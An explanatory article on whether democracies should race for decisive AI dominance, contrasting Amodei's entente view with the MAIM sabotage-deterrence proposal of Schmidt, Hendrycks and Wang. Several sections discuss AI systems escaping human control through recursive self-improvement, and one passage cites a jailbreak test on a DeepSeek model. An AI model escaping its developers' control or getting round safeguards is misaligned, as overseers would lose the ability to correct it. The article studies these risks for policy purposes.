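# Technology leaders who argue against a race for decisive AI dominance

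## What is decisive AI dominance, and why do some leaders want democracies to have it?

A decisive advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) is a lead so large that rival states can no longer resist or deter the state that holds it. No state has one now. The idea entered policy debate because some developers of the most capable AI systems expect AI to outdo humans at most intellectual work within a few years and to bring military and economic power as a result.

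Technology leaders disagree about what democracies should do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, wants a coalition of democracies to secure an AI lead and use it to draw in or contain other countries. His position is called the entente view, from the French word for an understanding between states. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, are among those who argue against racing for dominance. These critics expect rivals to respond to such a race with hostile acts, fear that hurried developers would lose control of their systems, or both.

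### How AI could produce a decisive advantage

The debate rests on a forecast about what AI will be able to do. People in the field often speak of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), calls AGI an imprecise term and prefers "powerful AI". He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, uses a computer as a remote employee would, works alone on tasks that last days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A government that owned such a system could use it for cyberattacks, weapons research, intelligence and industry all at once.

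Cyberattack is the nearest of these. Jim Mitre is a vice president of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, his 2025 testimony to the US Senate, he asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to one million programmers, each as capable as the best 1 percent of humans. Large computer networks contain undiscovered flaws, and finding them takes skilled labour. An attacker with a million tireless experts could secretly collect these flaws and use them all on the same day, before the defender had repaired any. Mitre calls this a "splendid first cyber strike".

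Part of that capability already exists. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software flaws and link them together without human help. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the makers of the Firefox browser used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Attackers could use the same tool to find flaws to exploit, so much depends on which side has it first and how long the other side has to wait.

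The argument is more speculative for weapons and intelligence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed, AI-controlled drones, better designed than any rival's and faster to build. He also imagines an AI that can break into almost any computer system and make sense of the world's electronic communications, and one that advises a government on strategy as a "virtual Bismarck".

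A country would gain dominance more slowly through economic growth. Amodei thinks powerful AI might allow sustained growth of 10 to 20 percent a year. An economy growing by 15 percent a year doubles in about five years, compared with 28 years at 2.5 percent. That difference would transform the balance between two countries, but only if one of them kept the technology to itself for most of those five years.

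A short lead could also grow through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. In January 2026 Amodei thought that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor without human help, and he worried that whoever reached that point first could pull away from everyone else. RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, describe a broader expectation that the first state to reach AGI will enjoy an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They regard an all-out race driven by that expectation as a serious danger to the United States itself.

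### Disarming first strikes and the nuclear deterrent

Anyone who claims that AI could make one great power dominant has to account for nuclear weapons. A disarming first strike is a surprise attack that destroys or disables so much of an enemy's nuclear force that the enemy cannot inflict unbearable damage in return. Nuclear states guard against it by making sure that some weapons would survive. They hide missiles in submarines, put others on mobile launchers or in hardened silos, and watch for incoming attacks with radars and satellites. If a country has 200 warheads and an attack destroys 95 percent of them, the remaining ten could still destroy ten cities. The attacker therefore needs near-perfect success, and needs to be confident of it beforehand. Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the condition in which neither side can strike first without being destroyed in return. Under MAD, a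 country that is far weaker in aircraft, ships or money can still deter an invasion.

Amodei doubts that this protection would hold against a country of geniuses. Powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also suggests that even a fully working deterrent might not help. One state might take over another through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. Or it might attack with drones and bet that the victim would not start a nuclear war over them. Amodei grants that none of this may prove feasible and gives no probabilities, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on the deterrent, and he wants nuclear-armed democracies to strengthen theirs.

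### The entente view

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an otherwise hopeful essay about medicine and prosperity, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect that AI would by its nature favour democracy or peace. It seemed to him well suited to propaganda and surveillance, which help autocrats, so democracies would have to push for that outcome themselves. His "current guess" at how to do so was an "entente strategy", a name he credited to a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", and use it to set the terms on which the technology enters the world. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an early attack on the idea, *The Hopium Wars* (2024), in which he reported that others privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China".

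*The Adolescence of Technology* argues that the matter is urgent because automated enforcers would not refuse an autocrat's orders, whereas the soldiers, police and censors autocrats now need sometimes do. Amodei puts the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of concerns, because China is second only to the United States in AI and its government already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, ahead of other non-democratic countries that host large datacentres. He also lists AI companies, a warning that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlighted in its report on the essay.

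Amodei gives several reasons for democracies to seek a lead in AI rather than a balance of power. Defending against AI-built drones or cyberattacks would require comparable AI, so a country that fell behind could not count on countermeasures. Recursive self-improvement could turn a near-balance into a runaway lead for whichever side achieved it first. Even a stable balance might leave the world divided into blocs, some of them permanent tyrannies whose people had no AI of their own to help them resist.

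His remaining argument concerns safety, and it answers the charge of recklessness most directly. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology, Amodei said that he still worried about racing, above all about a race in which the United States and China were level at every stage, because neither would have a reason to hold back. He argued that a comfortable lead would change that, and in January 2026 he described it as a buffer of a few years that democracies could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. At the time, he considered any substantial slowing of the technology untenable because autocracies would carry on alone, but later that year he called for a slowdown himself.

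One weakness of the buffer argument is that a larger lead over China gives AI companies time to be careful but doesn't oblige them to be. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could use up that time racing one another. Amodei's remedy is a common legal framework for AI companies within democracies.

#### From chips to a coalition

By June 2026, Amodei had developed his 2024 guess into a programme with membership terms, set out in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It begins with the supply of advanced chips, which developers use to train and run the most capable models. A small number of companies in the United States and allied countries design and manufacture these chips. Members of the coalition would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries through export controls, the legal limits on selling them abroad. Amodei wants the United States to widen and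 tighten its existing controls on China and wants allies to match them. He backs two bills before Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, as a first step.

He does not expect the controls to work for ever. In an early 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he put Huawei, the main Chinese chipmaker, about four years behind Nvidia and guessed that the gap might take ten or twenty years to close. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he thought that denying China chips could delay its progress towards powerful AI by a few years at most, after which it would make its own chips. He thinks this delay matters because he expects powerful AI to arrive within those years.

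The 2024 essay describes using the lead to gain "robust military superiority", the stick in a carrot-and-stick policy. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that the only answer to autocratic threats is, at some level, to match and outclass autocracies militarily. He supported supplying AI to the defence and intelligence agencies of the United States and its allies, including to weaken autocracies from within. The June essay adds a mutual defence arrangement in which members would pool intelligence and jointly ensure that enough cyberdefences and drones are produced.

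Amodei would also place limits on the democracies themselves, which he compares to an immune system that protects the body but sometimes attacks it. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would permit fully autonomous weapons against foreign enemies but ban their use at home, and he wants courts, legislatures and senior officers to oversee them, perhaps through an off switch held by judges or a legal review panel. Every member of the coalition would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt similar safeguards.

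The incentive to join is a share in the benefits. In 2024 Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. Under the more specific terms of June 2026, members would trade AI products more easily, align their rules for approving new medicines so that AI-designed drugs reached patients sooner, coordinate safety testing of AI models, and help one another through any wave of unemployment.

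Countries outside the coalition would lose access to all of this and face a stronger opponent. Amodei wants membership to be as attractive as possible "and the costs of remaining outside it clear". The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and then admit less natural partners willing to meet its standards. Each country would keep authority over its own affairs. Ideally the whole world would join. In the 2024 version, even the worst adversaries eventually decide they are better off giving up the contest and taking the benefits than fighting a superior foe. He called the hoped-for result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious rival left. If some regimes still refused, the coalition would contain and outcompete them.

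#### Marines and swordsmen

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that a three-year lead in AI could be decisive. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, with ten million each working on military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence collection and analysis, and general scientific progress. A nation with powerful AI facing a rival that far behind, or one without powerful AI at all, could be like an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

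The number is a round one for a thought experiment; five months earlier Amodei had used 50 million. The three-year figure matters more, because it turns an ordinary technological gap into a military mismatch of several centuries, and he offers no calculation for it. His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives some reason for caution, since it argues that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns and that other factors eventually limit what intelligence can achieve. Ten million geniuses assigned to drone manufacture would still need factories, metals and electricity. The comparison also leaves out nuclear weapons, which no medieval army had. It is best read as Amodei's view of the stakes, based on what he believes could happen if AI research quickly put new weapons in the field.

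He had made the same claim more bluntly at the Council on Foreign Relations, where he said that whoever establishes dominance in AI "will have military and economic dominance everywhere".

### What Anthropic asks governments to do

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, is narrower and more practical than the essay about marines and swordsmen, which appeared a month later. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the gap is growing, so an ability that appears in the United States in 2028 reaches China in 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models trail by only a few months, and Beijing makes up the difference by putting them to use faster.

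To reach the better version, Anthropic wants governments to close gaps in the export controls. Smugglers move restricted chips into China, and US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Chinese companies can also rent restricted chips in foreign datacentres, because US export law covers the sale of a chip but not remote access to it. The company wants governments to shut both routes, tighten limits on chip-making equipment and spend more on enforcement.

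Anthropic also asks for a law that makes distillation attacks clearly illegal, and for help sharing information about them among American companies and with the government. In a distillation attack, a developer opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with a rival AI service, collects the model's answers in bulk, and trains its own model to imitate them. Finally, Anthropic wants the US government to promote exports of American AI, so that other countries build on American hardware and models before cheaper Chinese ones become established.

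These measures would also protect Anthropic's business from Chinese competitors, which is not an argument against them but is a reason to examine the evidence closely. The company points out that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when a common technique for evading safeguards was used, compared with 8 percent for American models. The figures support the claim that Chinese developers took fewer precautions. But the buffer argument also depends on a longer American lead making developers on either side more careful, and the figures provide little evidence about that.

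In the paper, Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and says it believes such talks go best when the United States has a large advantage. Amodei was less hopeful in early 2025. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the two countries might agree on something narrow, such as the danger of AI systems acting against human interests, but that talks would not end their rivalry.

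### A lead, a decisive lead and a monopoly

People in this debate use "winning" for three different aims, which causes much of the confusion. One aim is to stay ahead. A country that does so has better AI than its rivals and may benefit from it in trade, diplomacy and defence, but the rivals can still protect themselves and retaliate. Most of *2028* fits this description. Anthropic objects to the word "race", arguing that there is no finish line after which one side has conclusively won.

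A decisive lead takes away rivals' ability to resist or deter, though it need not neutralize their nuclear weapons. A state might be able to shut down another's power grid, defeat its conventional forces and read its secrets, even though an invasion would still risk nuclear retaliation. Schmidt and his co-authors, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, call this subnuclear dominance.

They reserve the term "strategic monopoly" for an advantage that also overturns nuclear deterrence and leaves every rival at one state's mercy. Control over the chip supply is not enough for this, since a coalition could hold nearly all the world's advanced chips and still face a hostile power with nuclear-armed submarines. They mainly oppose a proposed US "Manhattan Project" for AI, a government crash programme to build superintelligence first.

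Amodei moves between the first two aims in his writings. Democracies need only stay ahead to have a temporary advantage, or a buffer of a few years to work on safety. But he also wants them to be able to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries and to get adversaries to give up the contest. A government that is only somewhat behind has little reason to accept either. He has suggested that a three-year lead in AI might be like marines facing swordsmen, and the lead Anthropic hopes to see in 2028 is as long as two years and growing.

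He wants a coalition open to any state that meets its standards, not a strategic monopoly, and he describes one country's sole possession of powerful AI as a route to global dictatorship. Yet a democratic coalition with the stronger AI could just as easily gain the abilities he fears China having, such as finding submarines and blinding early-warning satellites. Chinese planners would have to judge the coalition by those abilities, because they would have only its word about its intentions.

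## Why do Eric Schmidt and his co-authors think a bid for dominance would backfire?

Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang argue against a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress on China. In the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, published in November, all 12 commissioners backed a call for Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. They defined AGI as systems that match or beat people in every cognitive domain and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". They wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and datacentre companies, and the defence secretary to give the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the highest priority grade, which moves defence orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

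That same day, the Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected that the call rested on "threadbare evidence". Two of the commissioners were still discussing the idea in February, when they spoke to Axios (2025). The following month, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that the country was at the start of "a new Manhattan Project" and would win the global AI race, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

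In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for dominance would probably end in extreme escalation with China. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and builds AI tools for the US military.

Schmidt and his co-authors describe the proposal in terms that go beyond its wording. They picture a compound in the American desert with the stated goal of building superintelligence and gaining a strategic monopoly. The commissioners mentioned neither a compound nor a monopoly, and gave their goal as "U.S. AGI leadership". Contracts spread over many companies' datacentres would be a less obvious target than one compound. But an AI that beat the sharpest people at every task would be close to superintelligence, and the commissioners themselves chose the word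 "racing". Officials in Beijing could reasonably read the proposal much as Schmidt and his co-authors did.

### Three strategies they reject

Hendrycks and colleagues reach their position by ruling out three others. One is a hands-off strategy, under which the government would leave AI companies alone. Its supporters oppose export controls on chips and mandatory testing for weapons-related abilities. They also want American developers to keep publishing the weights of advanced models, the numerical settings that let anyone with enough computing power run or retrain a model. They expect AI to help defenders more than attackers.

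Schmidt and his co-authors think attackers have the advantage in biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure. An engineered virus could spread while researchers were still looking for a treatment. Power grids and water plants often run old software that operators cannot update without interrupting service, so known flaws can go unfixed for years or decades. A developer who has published a model's weights cannot recall them if terrorists find a use for the model.

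They reject a voluntary moratorium because nobody could enforce it. Under this proposal the great powers would stop developing AI, either at once or when tests showed that a model had a dangerous ability such as skilled hacking. But armed forces want AI that can hack, so the test result that should trigger the pause would also give them a reason to carry on. Each side would suspect the other of working in secret, and without verification neither could prove otherwise. This objection is stronger against unsupported promises than against agreements in general. They go on to propose inspections of datacentres, which they expect states to accept because the alternative might be sabotage.

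The last strategy Schmidt and his co-authors criticize is the monopoly strategy, in which a single project secures control of advanced AI. They mention an international version, a "CERN for AI", but think policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national one. Satellites could easily spot an American project's compound, and missiles could easily hit it. Many of the project's top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals, because China produces so much of the field's talent. The co-authors think China would not wait for the United States to either dictate terms or lose control of its own creation, as the plan assumes.

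### The control dilemma

A state that races to build superintelligence could lose control of the system, which would endanger every country, including its own. If it keeps control, it gains the power to dominate or destroy its rivals. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project in either case, and don't need to know which is more likely.

The danger of losing control comes mainly from recursive self-improvement. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. A developer who ran 10,000 copies would have the raw speed of a million human researchers. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade's work would take a year.

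Schmidt and his co-authors think that letting each generation of AI build the next at full speed would probably lead to loss of control. Today's safeguards are only partly reliable, and developers cannot rehearse the later stages without risking the accident they want to prevent. People might keep control by inspecting each generation before it built the next, but inspections would slow the work, and a state in a race would be tempted to skip them. The co-authors don't calculate how likely failure is. The dilemma they describe doesn't depend on an estimate, because a rival that expected the project to stay under control would still have reason to fear its owner.

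A race could also make leaders willing to accept more danger. Some scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. As the co-authors tell the story, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what chance of this would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. Calculations put the real risk below that, and the test went ahead. In an AI race, officials who saw defeat as no better than extinction might accept a risk of 10 percent or more, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. The danger also grows with the number of racers. If three states each ran a separate 10 percent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 27 percent.

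Compton's limit is harder to apply to AI than to the bomb. Physicists could calculate the chance of igniting the atmosphere from what they knew about nuclear reactions. There is no agreed method for calculating the chance of losing control of a superintelligence, so one government might estimate the risk at 1 percent and another at 20 percent for the same project. A government that took the limit seriously would have to wait until it could measure the risk, and waiting would be very difficult in a race.

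### What rivals would fear from a success

The other half of the dilemma is what a state could do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state with subnuclear dominance, which leaves its rivals' nuclear deterrent intact, might have, for example, a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure without warning, devices that burn out electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or far better drones.

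A strategic monopoly would also require weapons that defeated the nuclear deterrent. Sensors and AI might locate every mobile launcher on land, or make the ocean "transparent" so that missile submarines could no longer hide. A "fog of war machine" might produce deceptions so elaborate that an enemy could not tell whether an attack had begun. Missile defences might stop whatever the enemy managed to fire back. Schmidt and his co-authors also allow for weapons nobody has thought of yet, since a superintelligence would speed up military research of every kind.

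Schmidt and his co-authors compare a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, an image much like Amodei's marines and swordsmen. They largely agree with him about how much power such a state would have. Amodei concludes that democracies must reach superintelligence first, but Schmidt and his co-authors conclude that rivals would act to stop anyone who tried.

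These weapons remain speculative. The co-authors recall that the United States spent heavily on missile defence during the Cold War without producing a working shield against nuclear attack, and they point out that even weapons designed by a superintelligence would have to be built in factories. These doubts weaken the case that a race could be won more than the case that it would be provocative, because a rival would act on what it feared the project might achieve. A delay between designing a weapon and deploying it would also give the rival a last chance to strike.

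Schmidt and his co-authors cite the early nuclear age as evidence that threatened states think this way. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to stop its rise. In the early 1960s the US government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers. These cases show that frightened people consider preventive attacks, but also that American leaders decided to live with a hostile nuclear state. A saboteur did act against Iran, using the Stuxnet computer worm to damage its nuclear facilities, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

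A project that fell short of its goal could also do harm. In one outcome that Schmidt and his co-authors describe, an American crash programme gets ahead of China, escapes sabotage and stays under control, but never produces a superintelligence or a decisive weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, but Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation. The United States gains very little and faces a more hostile China.

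### A rival's calculation

To use invented numbers, suppose a rival thinks a foreign AI project has a 10 percent chance of escaping control, a 30 percent chance of succeeding under control, and a 60 percent chance of coming to nothing. If the rival puts its own loss at 100 in either of the first two cases, doing nothing has an expected loss of 40, with 10 from the possible accident and 30 from the possible success.

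Suppose the rival has a 60 percent chance of stopping the project through sabotage. Sabotage would then reduce the rival's expected loss of 40 by 60 percent, or 24. The attack is worthwhile if the rival expects to lose less than 24 from retaliation, including retaliation for failed sabotage.

The project's owner might try to reassure the rival by making the system safer. The table compares the original case with three variations, still using invented numbers.

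| Case | Chance of lost control | Chance of controlled success | Cost of doing nothing | Saving from sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original project | 10% | 30% | 40 | 24 |
| Perfectly safe, no more likely to succeed | 0% | 30% | 30 | 18 |
| Perfectly safe, with former accidents now successes | 0% | 40% | 40 | 24 |
| Original odds, but the rival expects a success to cost it only 20 | 10% | 30% | 16 | 9.6 |

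Safety work reduces only the risk of an accident, so even a perfectly safe project leaves the rival facing an expected loss of 30. If the work turns would-be accidents into successes, the rival is no better off, because the danger of an AI controlled by its enemy replaces the danger of an uncontrolled one. The rival's incentive to attack falls most when it has less to fear from a success, for instance because it trusts the owner to share the benefits or accept limits on its use of the system.

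This is a problem for the entente view. Using part of a lead to work on safety would address a rival's fear of an accident, but a longer lead would increase its fear of defeat. Amodei's offer to share benefits addresses the fear of defeat only if the rival believes the offer and can accept its conditions.

The calculation depends most on the assumed 60 percent chance that sabotage works. Experts at RAND thought the co-authors had made "optimistic assumptions", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against ‘Manhattan Project’ race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Cloud computing makes it less likely that a project would sit in one place where it could be attacked, and spies had trouble judging even how far a rival had got with nuclear weapons. If sabotage had only a 10 percent chance of working, it would save the rival 4 instead of 24, and fairly mild retaliation would be enough to deter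 the rival from trying it. The rival would then have as much reason as before to fear the result of the race, but no good way to stop it.

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks on AI facilities. They argue that states already have the means and motive to threaten sabotage, and they want to turn that threat into a stable form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They also do not want to rule out superintelligence forever. If rivalry eased, they would accept a slow attempt at recursive self-improvement supervised by several countries, with a very low tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

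### Schmidt's record

Schmidt has spent years trying to strengthen the United States against China. He led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal advisory body, from 2018 to 2021. He then co-founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington nonprofit that he chaired and largely funded. The nonprofit's 2025 exhibition brought together military officers, officials and weapons makers (Goldman, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt’s AI Expo serves up visions of war*).

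In his speech there, he imagined a rival six months behind the United States that realized it would never catch up once progress became steep enough, and said it would have to consider bombing American datacentres. He also described the armed forces he would build from scratch, with one layer of drones to watch the ground and another to bomb targets found by the first. He wanted some government money to go to the companies developing such weapons.

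Schmidt has also tried to hold China back. In a filmed talk that drew wide attention in China in June 2026, he said that he and others in government had worked hard to limit China's supply of AI chips and that the policy was beginning to fail, according to a report by the Chinese technology news site ITHome, *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源：不受我们控制，我很不喜欢* (2026).

Since publishing the paper, Schmidt has acquired a larger financial interest in the growth of AI. In 2025 he co-founded and became chairman of Bolt Data & Energy, which plans to build power stations and datacentres in West Texas. He told Blum (2026), in *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger*, that the country needed such infrastructure to "keep America competitive". He also bought control of the rocket maker Relativity Space and became its chief executive. He supports launching datacentres into orbit, which could become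 a business for rocket companies.

These investments don't explain his opposition to a Manhattan Project, because a government crash programme would need enormous amounts of electricity and computing power, which Bolt would be well placed to sell. The investments do give him a reason to favour building datacentres quickly and to dislike proposals for a general slowdown.

In March 2026 Schmidt told an audience, "I want to win the AI race", and said the country should do whatever that took (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). He meant faster energy permits, more datacentres and more skilled immigrants, and said he was not suggesting "slowing anything down". He called China a competitor and rejected the word "enemy". He thought Chinese and American leaders might cooperate on AI safety, but perhaps only after a disaster had frightened them into it.

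Schmidt's wish to win doesn't contradict his argument, since one can want to be ahead without seeking a strategic monopoly, and *Superintelligence Strategy* itself includes a programme for military and economic strength. In the same conversation, though, he said that AI progress is "not stoppable or controllable by any government". This is harder to reconcile with his argument, because MAIM depends on governments being able to stop at least the most dangerous projects. He may have meant only ordinary progress, which the paper's proposals would allow to continue, but he did not make that distinction.

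By October 2026 Schmidt put China about six months behind the United States, down from his estimate of one to two years made a year or two earlier. He said that the contest was not zero-sum and called for dialogue, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026). China Daily is a state newspaper with an obvious interest in reporting such remarks, though they fit what he had said in March. Six months was also the gap in his bombing scenario, but the runaway acceleration that would put the leader out of reach had not yet happened.

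### Wang's record

Wang's public statements are harder to reconcile with the paper. On 21 January 2025, about six weeks before the paper appeared, he bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling President Trump that "America must win the AI war", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*. In an accompanying letter on Scale AI's website, he described "a new kind of technological arms race" and asked the government to outspend China on putting AI to use. He also asked for more energy, a better-prepared workforce, federal agencies ready to use AI by 2027, and rules that kept AI safe without holding it back, but he did not ask for a crash programme to build superintelligence.

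Alexandr Wang's tone did not change after the paper came out. A month later, on 9 April 2025, he gave a congressional committee a four-part plan to "Dominate, Unleash, Innovate and Promote". In *Statement by Alexandr Wang*, Wang (2025) approvingly quoted Trump's policy of sustaining America's "global AI dominance" and called the contest with China neck and neck. His proposals under "Dominate" were less warlike than the heading. He wanted a national reserve of government data that AI systems could use, and tax credits or partnerships to encourage companies to produce more data.

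Scale AI stood to profit from much of this. It sold training data, and Wang had complained in January that the government put about 90 percent of its AI investment into algorithms and neglected data and computing power. The company had just won a contract for Thunderforge, a programme that uses AI agents in US military planning.

On 1 May, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Alexandr Wang said that the two countries were competing for economic and military strength. He thought there might be "some winner-take-all sort of dynamic" because AI systems can improve so quickly. He supported "agentic warfare", in which AI agents speed up military planning, and careful testing before the armed forces rely on such systems. The transcript, CSIS's *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), does not mention deterrence by sabotage.

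Although Wang's record strongly suggests that he wanted the United States to win, it is poor evidence of how China would respond to an American bid for a strategic monopoly. The paper's prediction about that response could be right whatever its authors' motives. But the record is relevant to the hope expressed in the paper that states can compete hard in AI without appearing to seek dominance over one another. Wang used the word "dominate" for a plan that consisted mostly of organizing data, and anyone in Beijing who followed his testimony could easily have taken the word at face value. His remark about a winner-take-all contest is more serious, because a government that believed him would see second place as permanent defeat. By the paper's reasoning, that belief would drive the government to sabotage the leader.

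## How is deterrence by sabotage meant to work, and would it hold?

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state refrains from seeking AI dominance because it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang present MAIM both as a prediction of how frightened governments will behave and as a policy to make war between them less likely.

### How the standoff works

Each major power threatens to sabotage any rival project that might lead to AI dominance. To know what rivals are building, a state's intelligence services watch for new datacentres, large purchases of chips and changes in what leading researchers are working on. The state then has to distinguish ordinary commercial projects from those that might lead to dominance, with recursive self-improvement as the clearest warning sign. It lets rivals know that it would disrupt a dangerous project, and it keeps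 the means to do so. If the threat works, a rival government doesn't try for dominance because it decides that the attempt would waste a fortune and perhaps start a wider conflict.

The original paper holds that this condition largely exists already, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended that view six months later. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, point out that advanced AI takes billions of dollars' worth of chips, in datacentres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most AI companies protect their secrets poorly. A powerful state could also cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Spies and military hackers would need no persuading to take an interest, because watching rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it is already their job.

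A standoff requires each side to understand what the other would do, as well as to have the means of sabotage. In April 2025, Wildeford and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nations did not yet operate on any such understanding. They wrote that governments regarded training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a datacentre as an outrage. They also complained that the MAIM paper blurred the line between predicting MAIM and recommending it. A defender of the paper conceded in the comments that this could have been clearer.

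The same commenter added that a government has little reason to attack while it expects to stay roughly level with its rival. Recursive self-improvement would upset that expectation. By this reasoning, stealing a rival's model is a kind of sabotage, because it keeps the two sides level.

### The escalation ladder and the measures to steady it

The paper's escalation ladder has five rungs: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattack, physical attack on AI facilities, and wider hostilities against targets unconnected with AI. Physical attack is meant to be a last resort. Climbing one rung at a time gives the other side chances to back down. It also suits an attacker who cannot know in advance whether a mild step will be enough, as David Abecassis observed in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence.

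Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep the standoff from becoming a war. Rivals would agree on thresholds for attack, so that nobody attacked a datacentre that only ran public chatbots. Developers would put their largest datacentres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people. Governments would avoid fortifying AI projects, because a rival that expected to lose its chance of stopping a project might strike early. Inspectors, helped by AI, would check what datacentres were doing. States could also set up a joint off-switch to halt a dangerous project without attacking it.

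The simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, because a state can watch and threaten its rivals without their consent. The inspections and the off-switch do need consent, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to produce it.

The advice against fortification is the hardest to follow. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, says deterrence would require security strong enough to keep AI models away from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the work. That balance would be hard to strike, and it would shift as AI improved both hacking and defence. A company that fixed its security flaws to keep out criminals might also lock out the foreign spies on whom deterrence depends.

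Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can replace spying and sabotage with a system of verification. The original paper also allows for a slow, jointly supervised attempt at recursive self-improvement, which would come later, after a period of economic growth and better relations. Inspectors would still have to show that this shared project was the only one, or every participant would want to keep its saboteurs ready.

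### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two kinds of deterrence work differently.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened loss | The attacker's cities and people | The rival's AI project, with wider attacks in reserve |
| Timing | After a nuclear attack | Before the project succeeds |
| Visibility of the trigger | Radars and satellites can detect a missile launch | Dangerous research can look like ordinary work |
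| Recovery | Practically impossible | Often possible, by restarting or rebuilding |

Under MAD, a government can wait until it is sure an attack has begun, because its submarines will survive to retaliate. Under MAIM, it has to act on a forecast, because it may lose its only chance if it waits. Nuclear powers also protect the weapons they would retaliate with, but under MAIM they would have to leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage.

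Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that made MAD work. They judged that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear red line and the ability to tell who had attacked, and that the other three are doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that comparing MAIM with MAD is the wrong test. They drew the parallel as a teaching aid, and they think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer match. They say that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible.

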